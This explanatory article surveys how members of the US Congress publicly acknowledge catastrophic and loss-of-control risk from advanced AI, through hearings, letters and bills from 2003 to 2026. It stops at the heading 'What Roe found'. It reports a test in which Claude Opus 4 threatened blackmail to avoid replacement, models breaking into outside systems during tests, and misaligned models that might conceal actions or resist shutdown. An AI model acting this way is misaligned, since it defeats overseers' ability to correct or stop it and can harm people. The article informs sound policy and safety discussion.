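# Legislators who acknowledge the risks of advanced AI: the US Congress and parliaments abroad

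## What it means for a legislator to acknowledge advanced AI risk

Since 2023, a growing number of legislators in the US Congress and parliaments abroad have said publicly that very capable artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe or escape human control. Campaigners, journalists and volunteers keep lists of these legislators, but their totals differ because they use different criteria. A total means little unless the reader knows what a legislator had to do to be included.

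The compilers are looking for acknowledgement, meaning a public, attributable act by which a legislator treats catastrophic or existential risk from advanced AI as real. A private worry does not qualify. The legislator does not have to think disaster is likely, just as someone who buys fire insurance does not have to expect the house to burn down.

Reported speech is harder to classify. Politicians often mention that experts are worried, which commits them only to the claim that experts are worried. An online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a page, *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, that collects remarks by US politicians, several of which report other people's fears in this way. One speaker describes "very knowledgeable people" who fear that humans will be unable to control the technology, and says no more. Another mentions scientists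 who fear the end of humanity, but then takes a position by adding, "I don't think we can afford to ignore that."

### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human ability across most cognitive tasks, but there is no agreed precise definition. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, defines it as AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of its thinking, and proposes measuring this with the kinds of tests psychologists use on people. Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, has set a higher bar. He describes a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", which is more than any one well-educated adult can do. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) compares these and other definitions and rejects them, partly by arguing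 that human cognition is not very general. Legislators seldom say which definition they mean, so two members who both expect AGI within three years may be expecting systems with different abilities.

Superintelligence, also called artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. One suggested route to it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same.

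Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries, describes how this might happen. Developers train a model on examples and feedback, but they cannot fully predict which goals it will learn. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A model is "misaligned" if its goals conflict with its developers' intentions, and a capable misaligned model might conceal what it is doing or resist a shutdown.

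How much damage follows depends on where people have deployed the system. Bengio and colleagues emphasize the systems it works with, the channels it can act through, and the actions it is permitted to take. For example, a system with access to cloud computing has more opportunity to copy itself onto other machines than a customer service chatbot, which has little. In February 2026 they judged that current AI systems posed no immediate risk of people losing control of them, and that the likelihood, nature and timing of the future risk were uncertain. A legislator who calls the risk real is therefore usually making a claim about future systems.

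Existential risk ("x-risk") is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. The latter includes cases in which people survive but can never recover their freedom to decide what happens next. Catastrophic risk is a broader term that means a risk of mass death or comparable damage, such as an engineered pandemic that kills millions but that civilization survives.

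Congress wrote narrower wording into law in December 2022, in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. The text on govinfo, the government's publishing site, defines existential risk as only "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". It defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The act's examples of such threats include nuclear war, asteroid impacts and the use and development of "emerging technologies", but not artificial intelligence by name.

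### Five concerns under one name

Politicians use "AI risk" to refer to at least five different worries. In loss of control, the danger comes from the AI system itself, which people can no longer control. Misuse is when someone uses a working system to do harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's network. The fear of losing a race to China is about who owns the strongest systems, and it assumes the owner will be able to control them. Job loss can happen even when the software works properly and is used legally, if employers find it cheaper than workers. Consumer harms are the most familiar of the five, and include chatbots that give children dangerous advice, scams, and leaks of personal data.

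Bengio and colleagues classify the risks a little differently. They place loss of control under "malfunctions", cyberattacks and biological weapons under "malicious use", and effects on the labour market under "systemic risks". Their classification has no heading for losing a race to China, a national strategy concern that is widespread in Washington.

Only loss of control and the more serious kinds of misuse fit the definition of acknowledgement directly. A senator who wants age limits on chatbots may be doing something useful, but is not acknowledging a risk of catastrophe. The same is true of a member who argues only that American workers will lose their jobs, unless the member connects those losses to a much larger harm.

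The concerns can also support opposite policies, since fear of losing control of AI is a reason to slow development and fear of China's lead is a reason to speed it up. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*, from December 2026, reports this disagreement. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats in the Senate, has called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, while critics reply that a pause would weaken the United States against China. Some people hold both fears. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said publicly that he was open to a verifiable pause if it was global and included China. Because he thought that unlikely, he favoured pacing development in democracies while using chip export controls and better laboratory security to slow China down.

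A remark is harder to classify than a policy. For example, a legislator might say, "We cannot afford to lose control of superintelligence." One compiler could file this under loss of control, reading "we" as humanity and the danger as a system that nobody can shut down. Another could just as fairly file it under the race with China, reading "we" as the United States and the danger as China building superintelligence first. The legislator's next sentence would probably settle the matter, since asking for limits on development would suggest a different meaning from asking for more data centres, so a list that quotes only one line from each legislator can leave out the evidence needed to classify it.

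Real remarks have the same ambiguity. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, has compared AI to nuclear power, which she called "a dangerous concept for the world" that the country managed to put limits around. Newsweek also reports that Slotkin wants a joint congressional committee on AI safety, modelled on the one Congress set up for atomic energy in 1946. The nuclear comparison could refer to a weapon in hostile hands, an arms race, or a reactor that its operators cannot stop. On its own, it shows that Slotkin thinks the danger is very large, but not which kind of danger she means.

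### What each act commits a member to

Legislators can acknowledge a risk in several ways, and some cost them more than others. From the least binding to the most, the usual acts are these:

1. A remark in a speech, an interview or a social media post puts a sentence on the record. The member can later explain it away as a figure of speech.
2. A question at a hearing enters the official record and uses up some of the member's limited time with a witness. But a question asserts nothing, and a member may ask whether AI could escape control in the hope that the witness will say no.
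3. A signed letter or statement ties the member to fixed wording, often drafted by somebody else. It has no legal force.
4. Membership of a caucus, a voluntary group of legislators with a shared interest, associates the member with a subject for as long as the membership lasts. It does not bind anyone to a particular measure.
5. Co-sponsoring a bill means formally adding one's name to a bill that another member has introduced. The co-sponsor now backs specific legal duties, and the companies that would bear them know whom to lobby.
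6. A recorded vote shows where each participating member stood on a text that may become law.

The order ranks acts by commitment, which can differ greatly from how clearly they show a legislator's views. Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of the annual defense authorization act for 2023, so members who voted yes were voting on an entire defense package. No one could infer from that vote what a member thought about human extinction, let alone AI. Sanders's call for a ban on superintelligence ranks lowest because it was a remark, but it shows his view much more clearly.

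Caucus membership is similarly weak evidence that a legislator acknowledges the risks of advanced AI. In early December 2026, Democrats George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia joined Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas to launch the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. A colleague could join out of interest in either safety or innovation. Whitesides's statement is better evidence, because he calls "safe, secure, and controllable AI" the only way to get the benefits of the technology, though the word "controllable" does not specify what would happen without control.

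Acknowledging a danger is also separate from wanting Congress to regulate it. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican representative from Kentucky, responded to Amodei's call for AI legislation by arguing that technology executives write the laws meant to govern them. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," Massie wrote, according to Newsweek. He could hold this view of Congress and its donors whether he was greatly alarmed about superintelligence or not at all, so a compiler would need another remark from him before classifying his position on the risk.

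### The chambers and who controls them

The US Congress consists of a Senate with 100 members and a House of Representatives with 435 voting members. Britain's Parliament consists of the House of Commons, whose 650 members are elected, and the House of Lords, whose members are not elected and so don't risk losing a seat by signing a statement. Because the chambers differ in size, fifty signatories would be half of the Senate but about 11 percent of the House and under 8 percent of the Commons.

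Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections. They will hold the Senate by 56 seats to 44 (Associated Press, *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats*, 2026), counting two independents who sit with them (Stevenson, *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*). In the House, they had 260 seats to the Republicans' 173 on 4 December (Lee, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*, 2026). The two remaining seats, both in Louisiana, have runoffs on 12 December (Skinner, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*, 2026). Each runoff has one Democrat and one Republican, so the final division will be between 260–175 and 262–173.

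Republicans control Congress until the new one meets in January 2027, with 53 senators and a narrow House majority. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that the Republican Congress mostly promoted AI development and declined to pass restrictions on it, and that Democrats plan many bills on AI systems and data centres. Democrats will need more than majorities in both chambers to make such bills law, since ending debate in the Senate normally takes 60 votes and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of those voting in each chamber.

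The change of control could still affect the lists. The majority party's committee chairs can call hearings, and Stevenson expects Democrats to gain that power immediately. More hearings on AI would give members of both parties more occasions to ask about its dangers, so a count that includes hearing questions could rise in 2027 even if no member has changed their mind.

### Two meanings of a bipartisan split

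A bipartisan split is how the legislators in a count divide between the parties. People use "bipartisan" in a weaker sense, to mean that the count includes members of both parties, and in a stronger sense, to mean that it includes roughly equal numbers from each. Two Democrats and a Republican founded the new House caucus, so the founders are bipartisan in the weaker sense, but three people are too few to test the stronger one.

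Equal numbers can also mislead, because the parties are rarely the same size. Suppose a list includes 30 Democratic representatives and 20 Republican ones. Late in 2026 the outgoing House had 214 Democrats and 217 Republicans, so the list would include 14 percent of the Democrats and 9 percent of the Republicans, a clear Democratic lean. In the House that meets in January, with 260 Democrats and 173 Republicans, the same counts would be between 11 and 12 percent of each party.

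## Statements in the US Congress from 2007 to the summer of 2026

### Brad Sherman and the successor species

Brad Sherman, a Democratic representative from California, was asking about machines smarter than people about twenty years before most of Congress took up the subject. At a House hearing on nanotechnology in April 2003, he asked the witnesses how long it would be until artificial intelligence surpassed human intelligence. Their answers ranged from 25 to 45 years, according to a summary headed *House Science Committee*. Sherman (2007), in *Engineered Intelligence*, a speech to a healthcare technology conference, remembered this as a consensus of roughly 25 years, the low end of the range. (The published text includes revisions from 2013, so some of the wording may be later than the speech.)

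Sherman used "engineered intelligence" to mean any intelligence beyond a human's that computer engineers or bioengineers might create. Sherman, who had chaired the House subcommittee on nonproliferation, called it "more explosive than even the spread of nuclear weapons". His reasoning about computers is close to the modern argument that people could lose control of AI. He expected people to use intelligent computers to create more intelligent ones, in "a positive feedback loop". When some people told him not to worry because a malevolent computer would be stuck in a box, he replied that somebody would sell it hands in return for a good stock tip.

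Sherman thought the danger came from ambition rather than from intelligence itself. By ambition he meant a survival instinct combined with a desire to change the surroundings to survive. He said his washing machine did not seem to care whether he turned it off, but his pet mouse did. Living things have ambition, in his view, because the microbes that didn't try to survive died out, which leaves open whether a computer would have any. He therefore urged DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to develop computers that were as useful as possible while avoiding self-awareness, "or at least ambition".

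Sherman was plainly worried about loss of control, but his feelings were mixed, and he did not know "whether to cry or rejoice". Much of the speech is about bioengineering, including a 2,000-pound mammal with a 300-pound brain, and he expected enhanced humans to arrive before any wholly new species.

Nothing in Congress seems to have changed as a result. The House Science Committee held a hearing on artificial general intelligence, and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of the AI company OpenAI, was among the witnesses. But in *Statement for the Committee on Science, Space, & Technology*, Sherman (2019) gave the committee his earlier speech again, with the same opening paragraphs.

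### The 2023 hearings and the closed forums

Congress paid far more attention to AI in 2023, after OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT made it familiar to the public. On 16 May a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, along with Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023), lists six Democrats and three Republicans from the subcommittee as present.

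The chair, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, opened by playing an AI imitation of his own voice talking about the exploitation of personal data, disinformation and inequality (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Later he reminded Altman of a past warning that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Within two sentences Blumenthal had turned this into a question about employment, suggesting that Altman might have had jobs in mind and adding that the effect on jobs was his own biggest long-term nightmare.

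Akin Gump's *Senate Judiciary OpenAI Hearing* (2023) records that two other senators, Dick Durbin (Democrat, Illinois) and Lindsey Graham (Republican, South Carolina), discussed the merits of a national AI regulator. Altman supported the idea too. A senator could want a regulator because of any of the five concerns, so this agreement between the parties is little evidence of what either senator thought of catastrophic risk.

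Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree, went further that month by signing an open letter with scientists and AI executives. The signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say*. A year later Lieu said he was still concerned. By then he and Sara Jacobs, another California Democrat, had added a provision to the House's draft defense bill that would require a human to take part in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, which addresses one narrow form of loss of control. Lieu said he and his colleagues were "still gathering data" on misuse, such as an AI system giving out instructions for a better biological weapon.

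Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who was then Senate majority leader, tried to educate senators in private. He formed the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. They held three briefings in the summer of 2023, including the first classified briefing for all senators solely on AI, and then nine "AI Insight Forums" with more than 150 experts in the autumn. The first forum brought together Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates with union leaders and civil rights groups. The eighth was about safeguarding against AI risks.

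The senators acted as moderators and wanted the experts to challenge one another candidly, which closed doors may have encouraged. But the public got the experts' written statements and no transcript of what individual senators asked or conceded, so these months of meetings add almost nothing to a list of acknowledgements. Some of the disagreement became public. An IBM executive told Roll Call that Montgomery had used one of Schumer's briefings to argue that AI was not an existential risk and that the country did not need a licensing regime. IBM preferred to let the courts hold developers and users liable for harm.

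### The extreme-risk framework and the Senate roadmap

In April 2024 four senators wrote to the working group's leaders only about extreme risks. They were Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, both Republicans; Jack Reed of Rhode Island, a Democrat; and Angus King of Maine, an independent who sat with the Democrats. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Reed's office, calls their proposal the first congressional framework to deal exclusively with such risks.

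They wanted a federal agency or coordinating body to oversee "frontier" models, meaning the most advanced models, which nobody had yet developed. Oversight would cover the models' hardware, development and deployment. Developers would have to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, and the government would review the safeguards regularly as the technology changed. Smaller models would be exempt.

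Romney, King, Jerry Moran and Reed all acknowledged a catastrophic risk from AI, but their concern was misuse, and none of them described an AI system acting against the wishes of the people running it. Romney spoke of "enormous risks to national security and our humanity at large", which on its own could include loss of control, but the purpose he gave in his next sentence was to stop "foreign adversaries and bad actors" from using AI to cause widespread harm. King also spoke of bad actors, Moran of extreme risks to national security, and Reed of "key catastrophic challenges".

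The working group published its policy roadmap the next month. Schumer and his three colleagues listed "potential doomsday scenarios" among the risks that had brought them together. They also noted that experts did not agree on what AGI meant, and asked Senate committees to define it, estimate how likely it was and how large its risks would be, and build a policy on the answers. Several of their other suggestions would matter for extreme risks:

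- rules that depend on what an AI system can do, with proxy measures where nobody can yet test for a capability directly
- a framework for deciding when the government should require tests before release
- a way to decide when a system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, as it does some nuclear information
- money to assess and reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats that AI makes worse

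In their roadmap, the senators did not take up the idea of an agency with authority over frontier models. Romney's group had asked for mandatory safeguards, whereas the roadmap encouraged committees to "consider", "explore" and "develop" measures. Its firmest figure was at least $32 billion a year in spending on AI innovation outside defense. The senators covered job loss and consumer harms in detail and repeatedly raised competition with China, but they did not explain how people might lose control of an AI system.

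Roll Call found only one mention of existential risk in the roadmap and the material released with it, a note that some participants in one briefing were "quite concerned" about severe harm. That count seems slightly too strict, given the doomsday scenarios in the introduction and the request to study the risks of AGI. But it is fair to say, as the article does, that the senators largely avoided the subject of existential risk.

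Romney told Roll Call that no American regulation yet restricted actions that could have "existential, or health, or other serious consequences". He doubted his proposal would pass that year, because "we move as slow as molasses". It did not pass, and Romney left the Senate in January 2025.

### The June 2025 hearing on China

A year later, several members talked publicly about loss of control at a hearing on a different subject. The House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party met on 25 June 2025 to discuss how America could stay ahead. The advance notice, the House Select Committee on China's *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025), used the phrase "AI arms race" in its title. Seven Democrats and seven Republicans spoke, according to the official transcript, the House Select Committee on China's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025).

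Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who lobbied for the AI Policy Network, told members of Congress that the United States was in two races. One was with China for economic and military advantage. The other was toward superintelligence, which Beall described as "humanity against time" because leading scientists feared that people might lose control of very advanced systems. He asked Congress to set up a classified programme to measure the risks of loss of control and weaponization. If uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, he also wanted a narrow dialogue with Beijing on reducing the danger.

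Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that winning the race was necessary but not sufficient, because "we have to get safety right". He expected AI comparable to "a country of geniuses in a data center" by late 2026 or early 2027. Clark also described an experiment relevant to Sherman's comparison of the washing machine and the mouse. Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company, and gave it emails implying that an executive would soon replace it and was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair to try to preserve itself. Clark stressed that this was an extreme test, that nobody had seen the behaviour in the real world, and that models from every major AI laboratory did similar things when tested.

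The third witness, the defense scholar Thomas Mahnken, was more worried that America would hesitate. He said it could lose by carelessly letting China take its innovations, but also "if we take counsel of our fears" and slow down.

Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, had raised loss of control before any witness spoke. He played a clip from *The Matrix* in which humans fight an army of machines, and said the army was a form of AGI. He defined AGI as AI that meets or exceeds human capabilities and can act without human intervention. He was partly worried about China, which he said was making an all-out push to dominate AGI. But he said that AI, whether American or Chinese, "should not be released until we know it is safe". He was working on a bill that would require AGI to be aligned with human values.

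Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, made the most explicit statement of the day when she told Beall that his testimony "makes clear" that superintelligence is "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". She asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their systems, and whether a loss of control by any country, "including our own", could create an independent AI actor that the whole world would have to deal with. She had run out of time, so she asked the witnesses to answer in writing.

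*Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?* starts its quotation from Tokuda at "Artificial superintelligence", so readers cannot see that she was describing Beall's testimony. The omission doesn't matter much, because she accepted the danger by saying that the testimony "makes clear" that it exists, and her questions take it for granted. However, the page doesn't name the speakers it quotes, so readers have to find the transcript to learn who they are. Of the page's quotations from the summer of 2025, the transcript identifies only Tokuda's and one of Krishnamoorthi's.

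Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, also talked about superintelligence, but he expected the first country to build it to become the superpower of the century and set the rules for everyone else. That assumes the country would control the superintelligence. Torres wanted to pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, and spent most of his time on energy supply.

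Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, made the most widely repeated remark. He said that what members had heard "has scared the hell out of many of these committee members", and that anyone who felt no urgency was not paying attention. This may be the hardest remark to classify, because it sounds like an acknowledgement of catastrophic risk but was followed by "Okay. I get it. We have got to win." Johnson understood Beall to have said that losing the race could cause a global crisis, but Beall had warned in his opening statement of a crisis if *any* nation, particularly a hostile one, developed superintelligence.

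Johnson then asked whether getting safety right would slow America down. Clark thought it would not, because seat belts and airbags had helped to sell cars. Mahnken answered "Absolutely" when asked whether too much emphasis on safety could reduce speed. Johnson said he wanted to believe Clark. Johnson's statements are much stronger evidence that he feared losing to China than that he feared losing control of AI.

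Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, voiced both fears, and they are hard to separate in what he said. He began by saying that America could win if government would "get out of the way" of its innovators. He then explained that modern AI systems effectively write their own rules, that they would soon be able to do their own research and development, and that they might solve problems "in ways sometimes that we can't control". He was describing recursive self-improvement and why it might be dangerous, but he went on to ask how America could harness automated research while keeping China from doing the same.

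Clark replied that nobody would want a system to design its own successor if it occasionally tries to blackmail people. Moran also asked for a red line that the Chinese must not cross. Beall said the line was a system that could "take control of its own destiny" and build its successors, no matter who owned it. Moran "absolutely" agreed, and added that America had to win the race. It is unclear whether he was agreeing that no one should cross the line or that China should not cross it first.

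Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, brought up the blackmail experiment himself and asked Clark whether he should be worried. Clark said no, because AI companies do this kind of research and publish it, increasingly in partnership with the government. He said severe risks were more likely to come from Chinese models, which nobody was studying as closely. Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt "a lot better". In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the commentator Zvi thought Dunn was right not to feel better. He argued that Anthropic should stress the need for testing but not use it to reassure anybody, and he accused the company of hiding how bad it knew the situation was.

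The other eight members who spoke mostly raised concerns that do not involve losing control of AI.

| Member | Party | What the member raised | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Moolenaar (chair) | Republican | Smuggled chips and Chinese military use of AI | Race with China |
| Darin LaHood | Republican | Whether state AI laws would slow America down | Race with China |
| Ashley Hinson | Republican | Chinese copying of American models | Race with China |
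| Zach Nunn | Republican | Chinese battle-planning AI and AI-assisted cyberattacks | Race with China, misuse |
| Seth Moulton | Democrat | Autonomous weapons and an agreement like the Geneva Conventions | Misuse, race with China |
| André Carson | Democrat | Propaganda and information warfare | Misuse |
| Shontel Brown | Democrat | Workers in places already hurt by automation | Job loss |
| Ro Khanna | Democrat | Jobs for young graduates, and mandatory outside checks on high-risk uses | Job loss |

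On this reading, two Democrats (Krishnamoorthi and Tokuda) and two Republicans (Dunn and Moran) of the fourteen voiced a fear of losing control. The even split may not hold across the House, because the committee exists to confront China and its members are not a representative sample. Two of its three witnesses had also just told them about the danger.

Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, a newsletter written that week, found a level of awareness that "would have been unthinkable just months ago". It called the mood more grounded and action-oriented than in spring 2023. It also noted that Congress seemed ready to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. When Moulton raised this at the hearing, Clark told him that without a federal framework, Congress should leave open the option of state action. Days later the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Beall, Clark and Moulton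 all wanted federal rules in any case, but by early December 2026 Congress had passed none for the most advanced models.

### Sherman's book and bill

By January 2026, Sherman had held up *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, at a congressional hearing. He recommended the book and complained that AI companies were not really focused on the issue it raised. Some people who worked on extinction risk from AI learned of his 2007 speech only after the hearing, although several of their organisations had already been in touch with his office.

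Rep. Sherman also wrote a bill, the AI Research and Threat Assessment Act, in consultation with Soares. The bill separates loss of control from misuse more sharply than most members do. It addresses the possibility that AI becomes a "creature" with its own objectives, rather than a tool in human hands. It would fund research grants and a programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal laboratory that develops technical standards. Researchers would look for ways to detect and prevent self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation, self-replication and the setting of independent goals in AI.

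The list closely resembles the one from 2007, and Sherman repeated his joke that meeting a more intelligent species did not work out well for the Neanderthals. He added that companies were spending trillions of dollars to make AI more powerful and had no interest in paying to keep it from developing ambitions, so government must spend a few million. He described the current research effort as "virtually" nothing. That is an exaggeration, since Anthropic's blackmail experiment was research on this kind of behaviour, though the commercial incentive he describes may well be real.

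Self-awareness is also a doubtful target, because Claude's behaviour in that experiment would be just as troubling if the model had no awareness, and researchers have no accepted test for awareness in a machine. Sherman himself had pointed out in 2007 that a self-aware computer would not necessarily be ambitious.

The bill would not slow AI development. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for an international halt, but Sherman's office considers even a pause unlikely. His endorsement of their book therefore shows that he takes its warning seriously, but not that he supports its remedy. In a 2026 commencement address at UCLA, Sherman called the bill "the most important legislation that I'll ever introduce" and described it as a small box to monitor the big box of AI. When he announced the address, he said he had also spoken about AI at a UCLA commencement 21 years earlier.

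In June 2026 he proposed a milder version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Sherman, 2026). It would express the "sense of Congress", an opinion with no legal force, that the government should work with AI companies on research into controlling these same traits. It provides no grants, creates no new programme, and relies on the cooperation of the companies whose motives Sherman distrusts.

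### The roundtable and the letter of May 2026

Elsewhere in Congress, the newest evidence was about hacking. In December 2025 Hassan and Ernst (2025), a Democratic senator from New Hampshire and a Republican senator from Iowa, wrote to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. His White House office coordinates cybersecurity policy. Anthropic had reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its AI to attack 30 organisations, largely without human intervention, and the senators were concerned about such misuse by China. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company limited access to selected customers.

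Nine days after that announcement, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, describes the discussion. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the panel whether, in the AI race, "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us", but wanted the government to fund AI safety research seriously. Crane's question probably reflects some worry, but he did not specify whether the destruction would come from AI itself or from people using it.

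Two Democrats spoke of disaster in more political terms. Dave Min of California feared "a revolution on our hands" once constituents began to feel the effects of AI. Maxwell Frost of Florida doubted that Congress would put guardrails in place before "the house is on fire". Neither explains in these remarks how AI would lead to disaster, and Min could easily be talking about jobs.

John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, had a more unusual worry, that an AI model might stop American forces from taking lethal action because it judged the action immoral. This is literally a fear of losing control. Others raised only privacy, sexual deepfakes and energy use, while Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, praised the industry and asked how districts could attract AI firms. The account records no decision or proposed bill.

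Four weeks later, on 13 May, 35 representatives signed a letter to Cairncross. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, led it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported 32 signers, but the final text, which Rep. Latta's office (2026) published, has 35 names. The letter does not give their parties. Matching the names to parties gives 19 Republicans and 16 Democrats:

- Republicans: Latta, Jay Obernolte, Nathaniel Moran, John Moolenaar, Gus Bilirakis, Vince Fong, Nick Begich, Mariannette Miller-Meeks, Jim Baird, Michael Rulli, Pat Harrigan, Buddy Carter, Randy Weber, Erin Houchin, Mike Haridopolos, Troy Balderson, Russell Fry, Julie Fedorchak and Gary Palmer.
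- Democrats: Matsui, Ted Lieu, Ro Khanna, Bill Foster, Josh Gottheimer, George Whitesides, Kim Schrier, Josh Harder, Lori Trahan, Marc Veasey, Don Beyer, Suzanne Bonamici, Sara Jacobs, Debbie Dingell, Laura Friedman and Raja Krishnamoorthi.

That is about 9 percent of the Republicans in the outgoing House and 7 percent of the Democrats. The letter is bipartisan in the stronger sense, unlike most other actions on AI risk.

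The letter's subject, software security, may explain why it drew support from members who disagree about nearly all other AI policy. Anthropic said Mythos had found thousands of serious "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers, in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99 percent of them were still unpatched when the company announced the model. The signers asked Cairncross for a plan to handle the flood of reports, wider access to such tools for trusted defenders, and help with repairs. In *Latta, Matsui, and 33 Members Send Letter to National Cyber Director*, published by Rep. Latta's office, Latta spoke about "China and other bad actors", and Matsui about protecting hospitals, banks and utilities.

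The signers also looked beyond hacking and asked for a way to spot sudden jumps in what AI can do, including help with biological or nuclear weapons and the ability to do AI research. They warned that AI systems developing their own successors could "materially shorten the time government and industry have to respond". Nathaniel Moran, who had made a similar point the year before, signed with 34 others. But the emergencies they listed were stolen models, unauthorised access, foreign copies and American models released without proper safeguards. None involved an AI system that its own operators could not stop, so a signature is good evidence of concern about serious misuse but weak evidence of concern about loss of control. Tokuda, Dunn and Sherman, who had spoken about that danger, did not sign.

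The signers wanted a staff briefing within 30 days and a written reply within 45. The White House was already working on AI policy, but Axios reported that officials disagreed about how aggressive new rules should be. On 2 June President Trump issued an executive order on AI innovation and security that assigned tasks to agencies including the Treasury and the National Security Agency. The same day Frazier (2026), in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, called the administration's approach to AI cyber risks "whipsaw" and questioned whether Cairncross's office had the tools it needed. Schumer, by then the Senate minority leader, asked the Department of Homeland Security for its own plan by 1 July. In his letter, which Senate Democrats published, he complained that the department's cybersecurity agency had lacked a Senate-confirmed director throughout Trump's second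 term.

The flow of public information may even have got worse. On 26 June Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser about reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Sen. Budd's office, 2026). Clark had recommended this federal testing centre to the House in 2025, and Latta's group had wanted it to help watch for jumps in capability.

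Later that summer, AI companies disclosed that models had broken into real outside systems during tests. Common Dreams reported that the chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus and other House Democrats called on the companies' chief executives to testify under oath. The people running the tests had not meant to attack anyone, unlike the hackers in Hassan and Ernst's letter, so the incidents were a small, real example of the control problem that Sherman had described in 2007.

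## The January 2026 count of members who take AGI seriously

Hearings and letters cover only the members who take part. In *What Washington Says About AGI*, Zephaniah Roe (2026) tried to cover every member by having one AI model research each of them and a second model grade the results. Roe, whose profile had earlier read "UChicago Student", posted the findings on 16 January as zroe1 on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss the dangers of AI. Repeating the procedure would cost about $300, or less than 60 cents per member.

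### How the procedure worked

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, searched the web for each member's public statements on AI. It saved quotations and notes on the member's position in a file that Roe published.
2. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, gave each member three scores: how "AGI-pilled" they were (slang for taking AGI seriously), how concerned they were about existential risk, and how much they focused on competition with China.
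3. Roe plotted the scores against ideology data from GovTrack, a website that tracks Congress and places members on a scale from left to right, and looked for differences between the parties.

The China scale ran from 0 to 100. Members got 0 if they did not mention China when discussing AI, or did not think relations with China were relevant. They got 50 if China was one of several reasons for their position, and 100 if it was the only reason and they described the AI race as a serious concern.

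This scale measures how exclusively a member talks about China, not how worried they are. A senator who was very worried about Chinese AI but also wanted privacy rules would score about 50, while a colleague whose only remark on AI was about beating China could score 100. Roe noticed the scores had a "strange distribution". One reason may be that the description for 50 fits almost anyone who mentions China and something else.

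For existential risk, Roe told GPT-4o that the most concerned politician would be one who thinks AI is a risk to humanity and "not just the US". Without that instruction, the model could easily have given a high score to Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican whose strong alarm seems to be about the United States losing. She said that if America fell behind China in AI, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison."

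The instruction separates members by who they think is in danger, but a member could still score high for fearing either misuse or loss of control.

When a reader asked how reliable such scores were, Roe agreed that they were noisy but thought there was much more signal than noise. Roe had reduced the noise by averaging the scores GPT-4o might write, weighted by the probability it assigned to each. If it gave 90 a probability of 60 percent and 30 a probability of 40 percent, the recorded score would be 66. Averaging doesn't correct a mistaken judgement, though, and a 66 could mean either that the model rated the member as fairly worried or that its probabilities were split between two very different scores.

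### What Roe found

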